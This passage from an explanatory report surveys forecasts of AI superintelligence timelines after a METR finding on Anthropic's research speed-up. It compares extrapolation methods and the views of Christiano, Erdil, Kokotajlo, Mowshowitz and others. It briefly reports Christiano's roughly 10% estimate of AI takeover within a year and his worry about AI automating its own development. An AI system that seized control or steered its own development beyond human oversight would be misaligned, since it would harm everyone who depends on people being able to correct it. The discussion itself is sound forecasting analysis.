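| Extend the growth of uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

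The first four methods mostly don't assume that automation will speed up progress any further, which makes their results more striking. But the methods are not independent, because most of them rely on information from one company. A result that extrapolates from about a year of unusually fast progress could also change a lot if the pace returned to normal.

The February date deserves the least weight. Even in the team's most aggressive forecast, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. The team kept only the runs that matched it, and so selected the fastest versions of a model that had just been badly wrong. If the error was in the model's structure rather than its inputs, those versions could be wrong about the future too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

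Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual and have large visible effects, now thinks it could happen very soon. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than 1%. He recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

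Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, writes that the board member changed his mind because of METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is that AI is automating its own development.

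This is less of a reversal than it seems, because AI generating more than $100 billion in annual revenue and proving hundreds of new theorems fits the large early effects he expected. But if superintelligence arrived within a year and soon made world output double in one year, the takeoff would be fast by his 2018 test.

Others changed their views for similar reasons. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and cites the METR report as substantial evidence. Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limits its usefulness. He still thinks so, but *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) defends his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of METR's finding gives superintelligence within a year.

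### Sceptics and more cautious forecasters

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10–20%. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says the evidence is too weak to show that the feedback loop behind such an explosion would continue for many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips and real-world data.

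Kokotajlo replies that companies are close to fully automating AI research, and that today's weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, would disappear quickly once research sped up. But he is assuming part of what Erdil doubts, because faster research alone may not remove those weaknesses if AI needs a lot of real-world data to overcome them. Even Erdil's 10–20% is a high probability for such an extreme event, and both men think governments need a plan for it.

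*nostalgebraist's Shortform* questions whether AI caused Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025. If reasoning models had doubled the pace and AI's help with research had doubled it again, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

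This explanation fits METR's finding that the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes all developers. A weakness is that Anthropic's large gains from this kind of training would have to have come well after it adopted the method, since it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could reason at length, in February 2025. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't use them to reject nostalgebraist's account.

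In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. The METR report changed his views less than it changed other people's, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

| Forecaster | View in November 2026 | Main reason |
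|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's report |
| Christiano | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | METR's report and mathematical results |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence around early 2028 | METR's report |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | AI improving AI |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly less likely than not | Companies' earlier statements and METR's report |
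| Erdil | 10–20% chance of a software intelligence explosion in three years | Doubts that the loop would last on fixed hardware |

### Two kinds of forecast

Forecasts based on scaling assume that more compute and better algorithms will keep improving AI as they have so far. They suggest a takeoff of a few years if Davidson's estimate of the distance is roughly right. They become less reliable after about 2028, when developers may be unable to keep increasing their spending and their share of the world's chips.

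Forecasts based on research acceleration can give much earlier dates, but they rest on less evidence. Several of those in the table depend heavily on one assessment of one company, so they do not independently confirm each other. If Anthropic's true speed-up were 1.2 instead of 1.9, most of the revisions forecasters made in November would lose their main justification, while the scaling forecasts would barely change.

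A halt in capex growth would almost immediately slow progress that comes from adding compute. It would stop a software intelligence explosion only if experiments need more and more chips, and studies of that question still have conflicting results.
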